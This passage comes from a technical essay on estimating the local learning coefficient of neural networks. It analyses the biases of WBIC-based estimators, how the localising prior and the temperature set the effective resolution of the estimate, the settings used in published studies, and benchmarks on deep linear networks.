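| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 3/4 | −∞ | 0.0103 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 1/2 | −∞ | 0.0100 |

The second loss is the first with w₂ measured in units ten times larger. The LLC is the same for both, but the PAC-Bayes measure is fifty times as large for the second. The third and fourth losses have different kinds of degeneracy, but the determinant is zero for both and their PAC-Bayes measures are nearly the same.

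Researchers who relied on the Hessian determinant knew that networks are degenerate, but some argued that this was not a major limitation. Lau and colleagues reply that this argument works only for a very benign type of degeneracy. In the fourth loss, for example, ignoring the unused weight leaves an ordinary quadratic, and half the rank of the Hessian gives the right coefficient, 1/2. In the third loss, half the rank is again 1/2, but the right coefficient is 3/4 because the quartic direction also contributes. The Hessian can, however, distinguish a sharp regular minimum from a gentle one, which the LLC cannot.

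Rescaling a weight can change the LLC estimate but not the exact value, because the localising prior penalises a one-unit change equally in every weight. With γ = 1 and a thousand data points, the loss w² gives an estimate of 0.498. If the weight is rescaled to u = 100w, the loss becomes u²/10,000 and the estimate falls to 0.014.

Lau and colleagues tested one such change on small networks of rectified linear units. They multiplied one layer's weights by a factor and divided the adjacent layer's by the same factor, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The estimate stayed constant as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. But they had to set a separate step size for each layer by hand, using the known factor, and they did not test other changes of coordinates.

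The estimator is also closer to PAC-Bayes flatness than the exact LLC is. The estimator and PAC-Bayes flatness both average the rise in loss over perturbed weights, and apart from the factor nβ they differ only in the distribution of the perturbations. PAC-Bayes flatness uses fixed Gaussian noise, which moves every weight equally, so the steepest directions dominate the average. The estimator uses the tempered posterior, which moves the weights less in steep directions and further in flat ones. This is why the first two losses in the table get the same estimate when there is no localising prior. If γ is much larger than nβ times every curvature, this adjustment disappears, and the estimate becomes nβ times the PAC-Bayes flatness with σ² = 1/γ, which measures total curvature instead of degeneracy.

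## What happens to the bias when WBIC is used to estimate the learning coefficient

The LLC estimator subtracts a baseline loss from a local WBIC and divides by log n. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the normal-mean model, with 50 data points whose sample mean equals the prior mean. The true λ is 0.5, and the baseline is the minimum training loss. The last column uses the exact free energy instead of WBIC.

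| Prior variance | WBIC's error in the log evidence | λ from WBIC | λ from the exact free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.464 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.496 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 0.4996 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 0.49996 | 1.38 |

As the prior widens, WBIC becomes a worse estimate of the evidence and a better estimate of λ.

WBIC is the derivative, with respect to β, of minus the log of the tempered posterior's normalising constant. When the multiplicity is 1 and we ignore sampling noise, minus the log of that constant is about βn Lₙ(ŵ) + λ log(nβ) + C, where C contains the width of the prior. Since C does not depend on β, it drops out of the derivative, leaving n Lₙ(ŵ) + λ/β. The free energy is the same quantity at β = 1, so it includes C, and estimating λ from it by subtracting n Lₙ(ŵ) and dividing by log n leaves an error of C/log n.

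The last column is in effect Lau and colleagues' idealised estimator, and WBIC, its practical substitute, is more accurate here. With a prior variance of 100, the idealised estimator would need about 10²⁰ data points to come within 0.05 of λ. The problem is just as bad in a large network, because halving the width of the localising prior changes the free energy by log 2 for every well-determined weight. At a million data points, that shifts the idealised estimate by 0.05 per weight, while each such weight contributes only 0.5 to λ.

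The two-weight network with true slope zero, whose λ is 1/2, behaves similarly. With a thousand data points, no sampling noise and weights between −1 and 1, WBIC gives 0.34 and the exact free energy gives 0.26. With weights between −10 and 10, WBIC gives 0.44 and the free energy gives 0.82. WBIC is still too low because the multiplicity is 2, which lowers the estimate by roughly 1/log(nβ). This error does depend on β, so taking a slope does not remove it. Even with a million data points, the estimate for weights between −1 and 1 is only 0.42.

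A misplaced prior also affects the estimate. When the prior had a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean was off by 1, WBIC exceeded the minimum loss by 85.5 at a thousand data points, which would give an estimate of 12.4 for λ. The LLC estimator avoids this by centring its localising prior on the trained weights.

### Which loss to subtract

Watanabe's theorem uses a different baseline, the training loss at w₀, the parameter that minimises the expected loss. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, n Lₙ(w₀) is on average d/2 above the minimum of n Lₙ, because the fitted parameter partly fits the noise in the sample. Subtracting this higher baseline gives an average estimate of λ(1 − β), or λ(1 − 1/log n) at WBIC's temperature. This average is 26% too low at 50 data points, 14% at a thousand and 7% at a million. The estimate also varies between data sets, and in the normal-mean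 model with 50 data points and a wide prior, it is negative for about one data set in twenty, even with perfect sampling.

The shortfall disappears if we subtract the loss at the fitted minimum instead. The singular fluctuation that Imai identified lowers WBIC by d/2 on average, and fitting lowers the baseline by the same amount. In a regular model, using the same data for training and for estimating the LLC therefore removes a bias, although Lau and colleagues worry that they "lose something" by doing so.

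Measuring the LLC on fresh data makes the estimate worse here, even though it avoids double use. If the training set and the fresh set each have n data points, the trained parameter's total loss on the fresh set exceeds that set's minimum by d on average. The shortfall doubles to 2/log n, or 14% at a million data points. If the training set is much larger than the fresh set, the trained parameter is close to w₀ and the shortfall is 1/log n, where n is still the size of the fresh set.

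Many researchers now estimate on a small sample. For example, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses 2,048 examples to estimate a related quantity. At β = 1/log n, a fresh sample of that size would give an LLC about 13% too low in a regular model, because the shortfall is βλ. But the paper treats nβ as a setting to tune, and a smaller β reduces this particular error.

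Imai's correction to WBIC, which adds an estimate of the singular fluctuation, therefore helps estimate the LLC only with some baselines. It removes the shortfall when the baseline is the loss at w₀. When the baseline is the loss at the fitted minimum, it would make a correct estimate 7% too high at a million data points.

### When the network fits more noise

In a singular model the two effects need not cancel. At WBIC's temperature, the average error of an estimate that uses the fitted minimum is approximately

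(gain from fitting − singular fluctuation) / log n

if the multiplicity is 1. The gain is the average of n Lₙ(w₀) − n Lₙ(ŵ). In a singular model it can far exceed d/2 because, as Watanabe points out, it is the maximum of a random function over all the parameters that give the best distribution. The singular fluctuation depends on an average over those parameters.

A single linear unit shows how far apart the two can be. The unit has ten input weights b and one output weight a, so its output is a(b·x). The inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, and the data are pure noise, so the unit cannot reduce the expected loss. The excess loss is ½a²|b|². By the product rule, λ is the smaller of 1/2 (from a) and 5 (from b), which is 1/2. But a·b can equal any vector of ten numbers, so the best fit can fit noise in ten directions, which lowers the summed training loss by 5 on average. Under the tempered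 posterior, a is mostly near zero and b can point in any direction. For each b, only the noise along b matters, so the singular fluctuation is about 1/2.

The table compares this unit with two models of a normal mean. The priors are flat, except for the prior on b, which only has to give every direction equal weight. The estimates are averages over data sets, assuming perfect sampling.

| Model | λ | Gain from fitting | Singular fluctuation | Estimate from w₀, n = 1,000 | Estimate from fitted minimum, n = 1,000 | Estimate from fitted minimum, n = 1,000,000 |
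|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean θ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean b² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Unused linear unit | 0.50 | 5.00 | about 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.14 | 0.82 |

For the linear unit, the estimate from the fitted minimum is more than twice the true value at a thousand data points. Getting within 10% would take about 10³⁹ data points. The bias matters when comparing checkpoints from one training run, because the estimate could rise as the network fits more noise, even if λ stays the same.

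An experiment designed for another purpose shows the same bias on a smaller scale. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, fitted a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 data points from a single Poisson distribution, for which λ is 0.75. One of their estimators compares the average loss at β = 1/log n with the average at β = 1000/log n. At the larger β, the posterior is so concentrated that its average loss is almost the minimum training loss, so this is nearly the LLC estimator without a localising prior. Its estimates averaged 0.808, which is 8% too high. Their other estimators were 0.5% to 4% too high.

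Lau and colleagues saw no harm from using the data twice in deep linear networks, but their experiments could not have revealed a bias from fitting noise, because each label came directly from the true network without added noise. The true parameter therefore already has the lowest possible training loss, and a trained network has no label noise to fit. Both the gain from fitting and the singular fluctuation are essentially zero, so the comparison shows only that training found good minima.

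### Estimating λ without a baseline

Liu and Suzuki estimate λ from the difference between WBIC's averages at two temperatures, a method from Watanabe's 2012 paper. It needs no baseline, because any fixed baseline cancels in the difference. For the unused linear unit at a thousand data points, temperatures of 1/log n and 1.5/log n give an average estimate of 0.52, compared with 1.14 when the fitted minimum is the baseline.

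Watanabe tested the method on reduced rank regression with 500 data points. The average estimates were within 3% of the exact values for all six ranks, although estimates from a single data set had a standard deviation of up to 5%. The two largest errors were for the two ranks with multiplicity 2, where the average estimates were 14.69 for an exact value of 15 and 16.53 for an exact value of 17.

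Imai's estimator takes the limit as the two temperatures converge, which turns the difference between them into a derivative. The result is β² times the variance of n Lₙ(w) over the tempered posterior, so it needs only one chain. When a mixture of two normal distributions was fitted to data from a single normal distribution (λ = 0.75), the estimator averaged 0.835 with 50 data points and 0.764 with 1,000. Using two chains, at β = 1/log n and β = 2/log n, gave averages of 0.863 and 0.777. More data reduced the bias, but the standard deviation of Imai's estimator stayed near 0.14, so an estimate from one data set was typically off by almost a fifth of λ.

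Imai also tried Watanabe's shortcut of reweighting one chain to imitate the second temperature, and reported averages as high as 1.54. These figures are doubtful because, when the temperatures are close, reweighting a chain gives nearly the same number as the variance of that chain, and the variance gave 0.835. Watanabe used the shortcut for the regression results above, so the error is probably in Imai's calculation rather than the method.

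Imai argues that the best temperature for estimating λ is the one that recovers the evidence. The normal-mean model with prior variance 1, where λ = 0.5, is a counterexample. At 50 data points, the variance estimator gives 0.42 at that temperature, 0.43 at 1/log n and 0.48 at β = 1. The temperature that recovers the evidence also depends on the constant C, which is unrelated to λ.

Takio and Suzuki keep a baseline but replace the loss at the fitted minimum with the training loss of the Bayesian prediction, the same quantity that Liu and Suzuki use in LS. It requires a second set of samples at β = 1. Their results for the Poisson mixture were:

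| Estimator (true λ = 0.75) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, 1/log n and 1.5/log n | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| Two temperatures, 1/log n and 5/log n | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Two temperatures, 1/log n and 1000/log n | 0.808 | 0.085 |
| Imai's variance | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| Bayesian prediction as baseline | 0.758 | 0.066 |

The Bayesian prediction fits less noise than the best single parameter, but using it as the baseline does not always remove the bias. For the unused linear unit at a thousand data points, the estimate would still be about 0.8.

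Estimators based on a variance are also more sensitive to a chain that samples poorly. In one such run by Takio and Suzuki, on a larger mixture with λ = 1.25, Imai's estimate rose to 4.07 and theirs to 1.59.

The ordinary LLC estimator's advantage in sampling error is even larger for a large network. If λ is 1,000, then with 200 independent draws and exact losses, estimating λ from the average loss gives an error of about 0.2%, compared with about 10% from the variance. Losses computed on small batches make the variance useless unless the batch noise is corrected for. With a million data points, batches of 2,048 and a variance of 1 between the losses of single examples, this noise alone would add 2.6 million to the variance estimate of λ. Taking more draws reduces the noise in the average loss but doesn't reduce its contribution to the variance. Cai has proposed a noise-corrected version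 of the variance estimator for the LLC.

The average loss may also not be linear in 1/β, in which case the estimate depends on the temperatures chosen. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, say that this happens especially in deep models, and reduce the dependence by fitting a local quadratic to averages at several temperatures. Their method addresses the spacing of the temperatures, but some error can remain however close together they are. In the normal-mean model with 50 data points and prior variance 1, WBIC with a baseline gives 0.464, two temperatures give 0.441 and the exact slope gives 0.430. The prior affects the parameter at every temperature, and removing the baseline increases that effect here.

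Good estimates of λ can also improve model selection. Imai estimated the coefficients that sBIC requires by simulating data from each smaller model, and used these estimates in place of the unknown exact values. With 10 to 50 data points, sBIC chose the rank of a regression about as well with the estimates as with the exact coefficients. This works because the simulations can use as many data points as necessary, even when the real data set is small.

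### What counts as a small sample

The biases shrink like 1/log n, so collecting more data is a poor way to remove them. Halving a bias requires squaring the number of data points. A shortfall of 7% at a million data points becomes 3.6% at a trillion, and reducing it to 1% would take about 10⁴³.

Part of this slowness comes from dividing by log n, which we can avoid by using the slope of the free energy against log n. For the normal-mean model with prior variance 100, the estimate from the exact free energy was 1.09 at 50 data points. Dividing the increase in free energy between 50 and 100 data points by log 2 gives 0.4999, with the sample mean still equal to the prior mean. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) uses this idea to define a "learning capacity" from the way predictive performance changes with sample size. The paper puts the correction at order 1/n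 for both regular and singular models. For singular models this requires multiplicity 1, because otherwise the log log n term leaves an error of order 1/log n.

All these rates assume enough data for the training loss to approximate the shape of the expected loss, which may not hold for a network with more weights than data points. For example, a linear regression with 1,000 independent inputs is a regular model, so λ is 500. But 100 data points can constrain at most 100 directions, and the training loss is flat in the other 900. With a very wide prior, the estimate from the fitted minimum is 50 at any temperature. With 2,000 data points it would be 500. The error at 100 data points is unrelated to 1/log n. It arises because the training loss, which the estimator measures correctly, is far more degenerate than the expected loss.

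Neural networks can have the same problem. CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Near a perfect fit, each image can add curvature to the loss in at most nine directions, so the whole training set can add it in at most 450,000. The ResNet18 image classifier that Lau and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 11 million weights. An LLC estimate far below half the number of weights is therefore partly due to the size of the data set.

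A network that can memorise its data also breaks the assumption that the gain from fitting stays bounded. Suppose training on a million examples brings the average loss to 0.01 below its value at w₀, a total gain of 10,000. If the sampler then moves to parameters that fit about as well as w₀, the estimate rises by more than 700. If it stays near the memorised solution, the estimate describes that solution, which may not be a minimum of the expected loss.

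Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measure how learning capacity depends on sample size. For many deep networks, they found that it was a tiny fraction of the number of weights. It levelled off at very small and very large sample sizes, with a transition in between. They suggest using this transition to decide whether to collect more data or try a different architecture. A network's effective complexity can thus be stable at a given sample size and still be far from λ.

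For the sampler, the relevant sample size is nβ, which sets how strongly the loss constrains the weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses a version of the estimator whose distribution is defined by the expected objective instead of a sample average, so it depends on n and β only through their product. Because there is no sampling noise to fit, the choice between w₀ and a fitted minimum no longer matters, but the error from multiplicity remains.

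For language models, it is unclear whether n should count strings or predicted tokens. Ji and colleagues ran one set of estimates on 128 strings of 128 tokens with nβ fixed at 1.77. WBIC's rule would set nβ to 26 if n counts strings and to about 1,700 if it counts tokens. At nβ = 1.77, an estimate of 10 means that the average loss over the sampled weights is 5.6 higher than the loss at the minimum, so the estimate reflects a wide region around the minimum rather than the limit that defines λ.

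## How the localising prior and the temperature decide what is counted

In the normal-mean model, widening the prior ruined WBIC as an estimate of the evidence but improved the estimate of λ. The LLC estimator's localising prior is narrow on purpose, which makes its estimate of λ too low. With 50 data points and a true λ of 0.5, the estimate is 0.464 when the localising strength γ is 1, 0.28 when γ is 10, and 0.057 when γ is 100. With γ = 100, it takes about 19,000 data points to bring the estimate within 5% of the true value.

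With one weight and a quadratic loss, the localising prior multiplies the exact value of 1/2 by nβμ/(nβμ + γ), where μ is the curvature. With many weights, the same factor applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The prior has the same strength in every direction, so the sampler moves along each eigenvector independently, with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ) where the curvature is hᵢ. Adding up the directions gives the LLC estimate:

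λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

Cai derives a more general version for checkpoints where the loss gradient is still nonzero, and it reduces to this one when the gradient is zero.

A direction with curvature γ/(nβ) adds 1/4, half of the 1/2 it would add if counted in full. With a million data points, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, this curvature is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The formula depends only on the ratio of γ to nβ. If γ were zero, every direction with positive curvature would count in full at any temperature.

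### Directions with little curvature

The loss w₁² + δw₂² shows how the estimate departs from the exact LLC, which is 1 for every positive δ and 1/2 when δ is zero. The table gives the estimate with γ = 1 and β = 1/log n.

| Data points | δ = 1 | δ = 10⁻³ | δ = 10⁻⁶ | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.997 | 0.611 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| 10⁶ | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.563 | 0.500 |
| 10⁹ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.500 |
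| Exact LLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

At a thousand data points, the estimate cannot distinguish a weight that matters very little from one that has no effect at all.

This probably explains a puzzling result in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025). Lakkapragada fitted 500 data points with polynomials of degree up to 1,000 and estimated the LLC with γ = 1. The estimates were below half the number of coefficients, and they were lower when the inputs came from a narrower interval. The model stays regular when the inputs are restricted to an interval, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. This contradicts Lakkapragada's explanation that the restriction makes the model singular by allowing different coefficients to give the same function.

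The curvature changes. If the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of x²ᵏ is at most 4⁻ᵏ, so the high powers hardly affect the loss. With mean squared error as the loss, β = 1/log n and perfect sampling, the formula gives an estimate below 2.5 at any degree, whereas the exact value at degree 1,000 is about 500. The small data set also contributes, since 500 points can constrain at most 500 directions, but this limit is far above 2.5.

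The quadratic formula doesn't apply to degenerate directions, where the prior can matter even more. Cai derives a closed form of the estimate for the loss u²v², whose exact coefficient is 1/2. When γ is small, the estimate falls short of 1/2 by about 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58). With a million data points, the exact formula gives 0.425 for γ = 1 and 0.278 for γ = 100. For a quartic loss w⁴, the prior starts to dominate when γ² exceeds nβ, so at some values of γ the estimate can count the quadratic directions but miss the quartic ones.

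### Effective dimension and learning capacity

Apart from the tempering, the quadratic formula is half of MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters. But MacKay chose the strength of the prior by maximising the evidence, so which parameters counted depended partly on the data. Researchers who estimate the LLC choose γ themselves, usually to keep the sampler stable.

Wesley Maddox and colleagues proposed a similar count for neural networks in 2020, called effective dimensionality. They sum hᵢ/(hᵢ + z) over the eigenvalues hᵢ of the Hessian, for a chosen constant z. With z = γ/(nβ), this is exactly twice the quadratic LLC estimate. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* cites their work as evidence that trained networks have far fewer effective dimensions than weights, but describes the theoretical basis for inferring this number from the Hessian as weak.

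The term "effective dimension" is also used for 2λ, where λ is the exact LLC, as in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026). For w₁² + 10⁻⁶w₂², this effective dimension is 2, while Maddox's is close to 1 unless z is around a millionth or less.

The learning capacity that Chen, Chang and Chaudhari measured is related too. Its definition treats 1/n as a temperature and asks how fast the average predictive loss changes with it. For a quadratic loss with a Gaussian prior of strength γ, the answer is

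½ Σ (nhᵢ / (nhᵢ + γ))²

The fraction is the same as in the LLC estimate at β = 1, but squared, so a direction at the threshold adds 1/8 instead of 1/4. Cai's variance-based estimator gives the same squared sum, with nβ in place of n. Lau and colleagues describe the learning capacity as a finite-n version of the learning coefficient. The formula supports this, since every fraction tends to 1 as n grows, but the LLC estimate is also a finite-n quantity.

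### Settings in published studies

Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log n and γ = 1 for their linear networks and for ResNet18. They advise keeping γ between 1 and 10 when a chain has problems, because the prior can outweigh the loss at larger values. For a small language model, however, they used β = 1/log 100 and γ = 100.

Later work on transformers has mostly moved further from WBIC's temperature. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, set nβ to m/log m, where m is the number of text sequences in one batch of the sampler. With m = 100, nβ is 21.7. Their sampling data contained a million sequences, for which WBIC's rule would give about 72,000. They chose a smaller nβ because, as nβ grows, the sampler needs smaller steps to remain stable, and then larger batches and longer chains to explore.

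*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for the language model Pythia-6.9B. WBIC's rule would give nβ = 10 for a data set of only about 36 sequences. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30 with a much weaker prior, γ = 0.01. The last column of the table gives the curvature at which a direction counts half.

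| Study and model | nβ | γ | Threshold curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, largest linear networks | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 4,600 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure*, regression transformer | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformer | 67 | 67 | 1 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 or 200 | 5 or 9 |
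| Hoogland and colleagues, one-layer language model | 21.7 | 300 | 14 |
| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 30 |

For the two-layer model, Hoogland and colleagues give γ as 100 in their text and 200 in their table of settings. For their regression model, they give values already multiplied by the step size. The entries above have that factor removed, based on the definitions in their tuning guide.

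The thresholds differ by a factor of about two million. Some of this may come from real differences in the networks' curvature, which few of these studies measured. But the settings used for language models also affect the estimate in ways that do not depend on the network. Hoogland and colleagues give the example aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃², whose exact coefficient is 3/2 for any positive a, b and c. At nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the estimate is 0.45 if all three constants are 1, and 1.47 if they are all 100.

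These settings also hide most of the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from simpler measures. The exact coefficient is 3/4 for w₁² + w₂⁴ and 1/2 when the second weight has no effect, but the estimates at these settings are 0.157 and 0.151.

Chen and Murfet justify departing from β = 1/log n by noting that Watanabe proved his theorem for β₀/log n with any positive constant β₀. This covers a fixed multiple of WBIC's temperature but not a fixed nβ, which would require β₀ to shrink towards zero as the data set grows. At a fixed nβ, more data reduce the sampling noise in the loss but do not lower the threshold, so the estimate need not converge to the LLC.

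Even the stated γ can be misleading if the chain is short. In the ResNet18 experiments, 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷ let a weight in a flat direction wander about 0.024 from its trained value, apart from any extra movement caused by noisy gradients. A prior with γ = 1 would allow it to wander about 1, so the short chain restricted the weight more than the prior did. In the quadratic model, the threshold is then about 0.25, roughly a thousand times the value in the table.

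Hoogland and colleagues recommend making γ as small as possible without letting the chain escape to a better minimum, and β as large as possible up to 1/log n. Following this advice lowers the threshold as far as the sampler allows, so two networks tuned separately can end up with different thresholds.

### The units of the weights

Rescaling the weights can also move a direction across the threshold, although it leaves the exact LLC unchanged. If we multiply a weight by c and adjust the rest of the network to compensate, the curvature in that weight falls by a factor of c², while the isotropic prior keeps the same strength in every direction.

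A single rectified linear unit with one input weight b and two output weights a₁ and a₂ shows the effect. For positive b, only the products a₁b and a₂b affect the function, so the exact LLC is 1. At a₁ = b = 1 and a₂ = 0, with inputs scaled so that each product has curvature 1, the quadratic formula gives 0.995 for a thousand data points and γ = 1. Multiplying the output weights by 100 and dividing the input weight by 100 leaves the function unchanged but lowers the estimate to 0.51, because the curvature in a₂ drops from 1 to 0.0001.

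In Lau and colleagues' rescaling test, the estimate stayed constant over eight orders of magnitude. They set the step size for each layer by hand, but if the noise is scaled to match, this changes only how quickly the sampler moves, not the distribution it eventually samples. That distribution still contains the isotropic prior, so the result suggests that the prior had little influence in that test. It doesn't show that estimates with γ = 100 or 300 are invariant.

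The scale of the weights can also change during ordinary training. If a network normalises the output of a layer, doubling that layer's weights leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvatures by four. At nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, reducing a direction's curvature from 5 to 1.25 in this way lowers its contribution to the LLC estimate from 0.26 to 0.11. The estimate could therefore fall only because the weights grew. Cai makes the width of the prior proportional to the overall size of the weights at each checkpoint, which would remove this effect if all the layers grew by the same factor. If they grow at different rates, each layer needs its own prior width.

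### When a count at finite resolution is the right one

The exact LLC may not be useful for understanding or compressing a trained network. If every direction had some tiny curvature, the exact value would be half the number of weights, as in a regular model. A count that ignores very small curvatures could be much more informative. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* gives a principled reason for a cut-off. In its scheme for encoding a model together with n data points, the best tolerance for error in the model shrinks like 1/n, because a finer description would specify differences that the data cannot justify.

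Chen and Murfet argue that the temperature is a "resolution dial". They break the distribution of text into modes, which are patterns such as two tokens that tend to occur together, and rank them by strength. For the simplest kind of token pair, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability. They prove that, under certain conditions, removing the weak modes from the data changes the LLC estimate by at most an amount that grows with nβ. Raising β should therefore make the estimate sensitive to rarer patterns. This sensitivity to only some patterns might explain why the estimator gives stable results for networks that have not reached a minimum of the full loss, since they may be close to a minimum for the patterns they have already learned.

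However, the proof requires nβM to be less than γ, where M is an upper limit on the curvature where the sampler moves. In the quadratic formula, every direction then counts less than half, so the theorem covers only estimates in which the prior outweighs the loss in every direction. For the Pythia settings, M must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements for large transformers, but cite a largest curvature of about 150 for a small ResNet. They suggest that halving nβ and doubling γ would be feasible, which would raise the limit to 120 but make the estimate coarser still. They also acknowledge that studies of transformers have done little to examine the effect of β beyond choosing workable settings.

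Counts at finite resolution can be compared between networks only if the resolution is the same. To check this, readers need at least nβ and γ. They also need to know how the weights are scaled and whether the loss is averaged over tokens or summed over each sequence, since this choice rescales every curvature. The number and size of the sampler's steps matter too, because a short chain can confine the sampler more tightly than γ does.

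Even when two networks are measured with the same nβ and γ, their ranking may depend on the values chosen. Suppose network A has 100 directions with curvature 100 and network B has 1,000 directions with curvature 0.1, with all other directions flat. At nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the estimates are 48 for A and 11 for B. At nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, they are 50 and 500. Both rankings are correct at their own resolution, because B's low-curvature directions add little to the estimate at the coarse resolution and almost their full amount at the fine one.

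Cai therefore recommends measuring at several prior widths. For five small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the variance-based estimates averaged:

| Relative width of the prior | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 |
| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 |

The fall and later rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and prior width, so the direction of change looks fairly robust. The size of the change is not robust, since the estimate fell between the first and last epochs by a factor of 17 with the narrowest prior and 1.4 with the widest. The slope of the loss also contributes to the first-epoch values. Cai kept the sampler's step size fixed, so some of the variation may come from the sampler rather than the prior.

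## How accurate the estimates are where the true value is known

Checking an LLC estimate requires a model whose exact coefficient is known, and the largest such models are deep linear networks. They multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, with nothing nonlinear in between:

f(x) = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x

These networks can represent only linear functions. But many different sets of matrices have the same product, so their loss surfaces are highly degenerate.

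### Exact values for deep linear networks

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of any deep linear network. If all N layers have the same width d, and the target function is a matrix of rank r, the formula reduces to

λ = (2dr − r²)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N)

plus a remainder of at most N/16, which vanishes when d − r is a multiple of N.

When a network has two layers of width 2 and the target is zero, the loss is proportional to the summed squares of the entries of W₂W₁. A regular model with the same eight weights would have λ = 4, but the formula gives 3 · 4/8 = 3/2 for this network.

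That is the smallest LLC of any solution, and other solutions can have larger ones. If W₁ is the identity and W₂ is zero, the product stays zero under small changes only if W₂ stays zero. The loss therefore rises quadratically in four directions, and the LLC is 2. If both matrices are zero, the point also lies on a larger, five-dimensional surface of solutions where both matrices have rank at most 1. That leaves three directions in which the loss rises, so the LLC is 3/2.

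Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, also in 2024, showed how to find the coefficient at any solution from the ranks of the matrices and of their partial products. They also found that in deep linear networks the coefficient is always half the number of directions leading away from the largest nearby surface of solutions. In general, half that number is only an upper bound. For the one-weight loss w⁴, the bound is 1/2 and the coefficient is 1/4. Tests on deep linear networks therefore don't cover the higher-order degeneracy that most clearly separates the LLC from simpler measures.

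### The first test

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks of six sizes and compared the estimates with the values from Aoyagi's formula. They used batches of 500, with β = 1/log n and γ = 1.

| Approximate number of weights | Data points | Step size | Steps | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
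| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates were close to the theoretical values over several orders of magnitude, both at the true weights and at weights found by training. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors for each size but give no summary statistics.

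The results exclude chains that diverged. The total of about 600 runs, including failures, suggests 100 per size, in which case up to 46 runs at the largest size are missing. Lau and colleagues mention both failed chains and limited computing resources but don't say how many missing runs each accounts for.

Because its labels are noise-free, this test checks the sampler but not the statistical bias. Its reference is also imperfect, because the test compares the LLC measured at a randomly chosen solution with the minimum over all solutions. The reference is exact if no layer has reduced rank, since every solution then has the same coefficient, but each layer had a 50% chance of being given a random, usually lower, rank.

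The LLC at a solution can be well above the minimum. In a network with layers of equal width d and a target of zero, the LLC is d²/2 where one weight matrix is zero and the others are invertible. This is a third above the minimum with two layers and approaches twice the minimum as layers are added. Compared with the minimum, a perfect estimate there would look far too high, and an estimate that was too low could look right. Lau and colleagues did not expect the coefficients to differ much between solutions, but said they were not certain.

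SGLD and the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) gave matching estimates on a small network of rectified linear units, with 100 to 100,000 data points, and SGLD was much faster. MALA uses the full data set for every gradient and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. The match is good evidence that small batches do little harm in this setting. It is weaker evidence that the chains ran long enough, because both samplers used the same step size and both chains could have been too short.

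### A benchmark with the right reference

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the estimates at solutions they had built so that the exact LLC could be computed. Their "special" solutions have the smallest possible LLC. Their "generic" solutions come from matrices of random rank and are usually less degenerate. Computing the exact LLC at a generic solution requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited those tests to networks of about 10,000 weights. The tests at special solutions used networks of up to 100 million weights.

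They tested five samplers. Three were SGLD and two adaptive versions of it, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, which scale the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum. All five used a million data points, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, and ran for 50,000 steps with batches of 500. The researchers discarded the first 90% of the steps.

On the small networks, with the step size that gave each sampler its best average accuracy, the results were:

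| Sampler | Generic solutions | Special solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low, with more spread |
| SGHMC | Accurate | Similar accuracy, with more spread |
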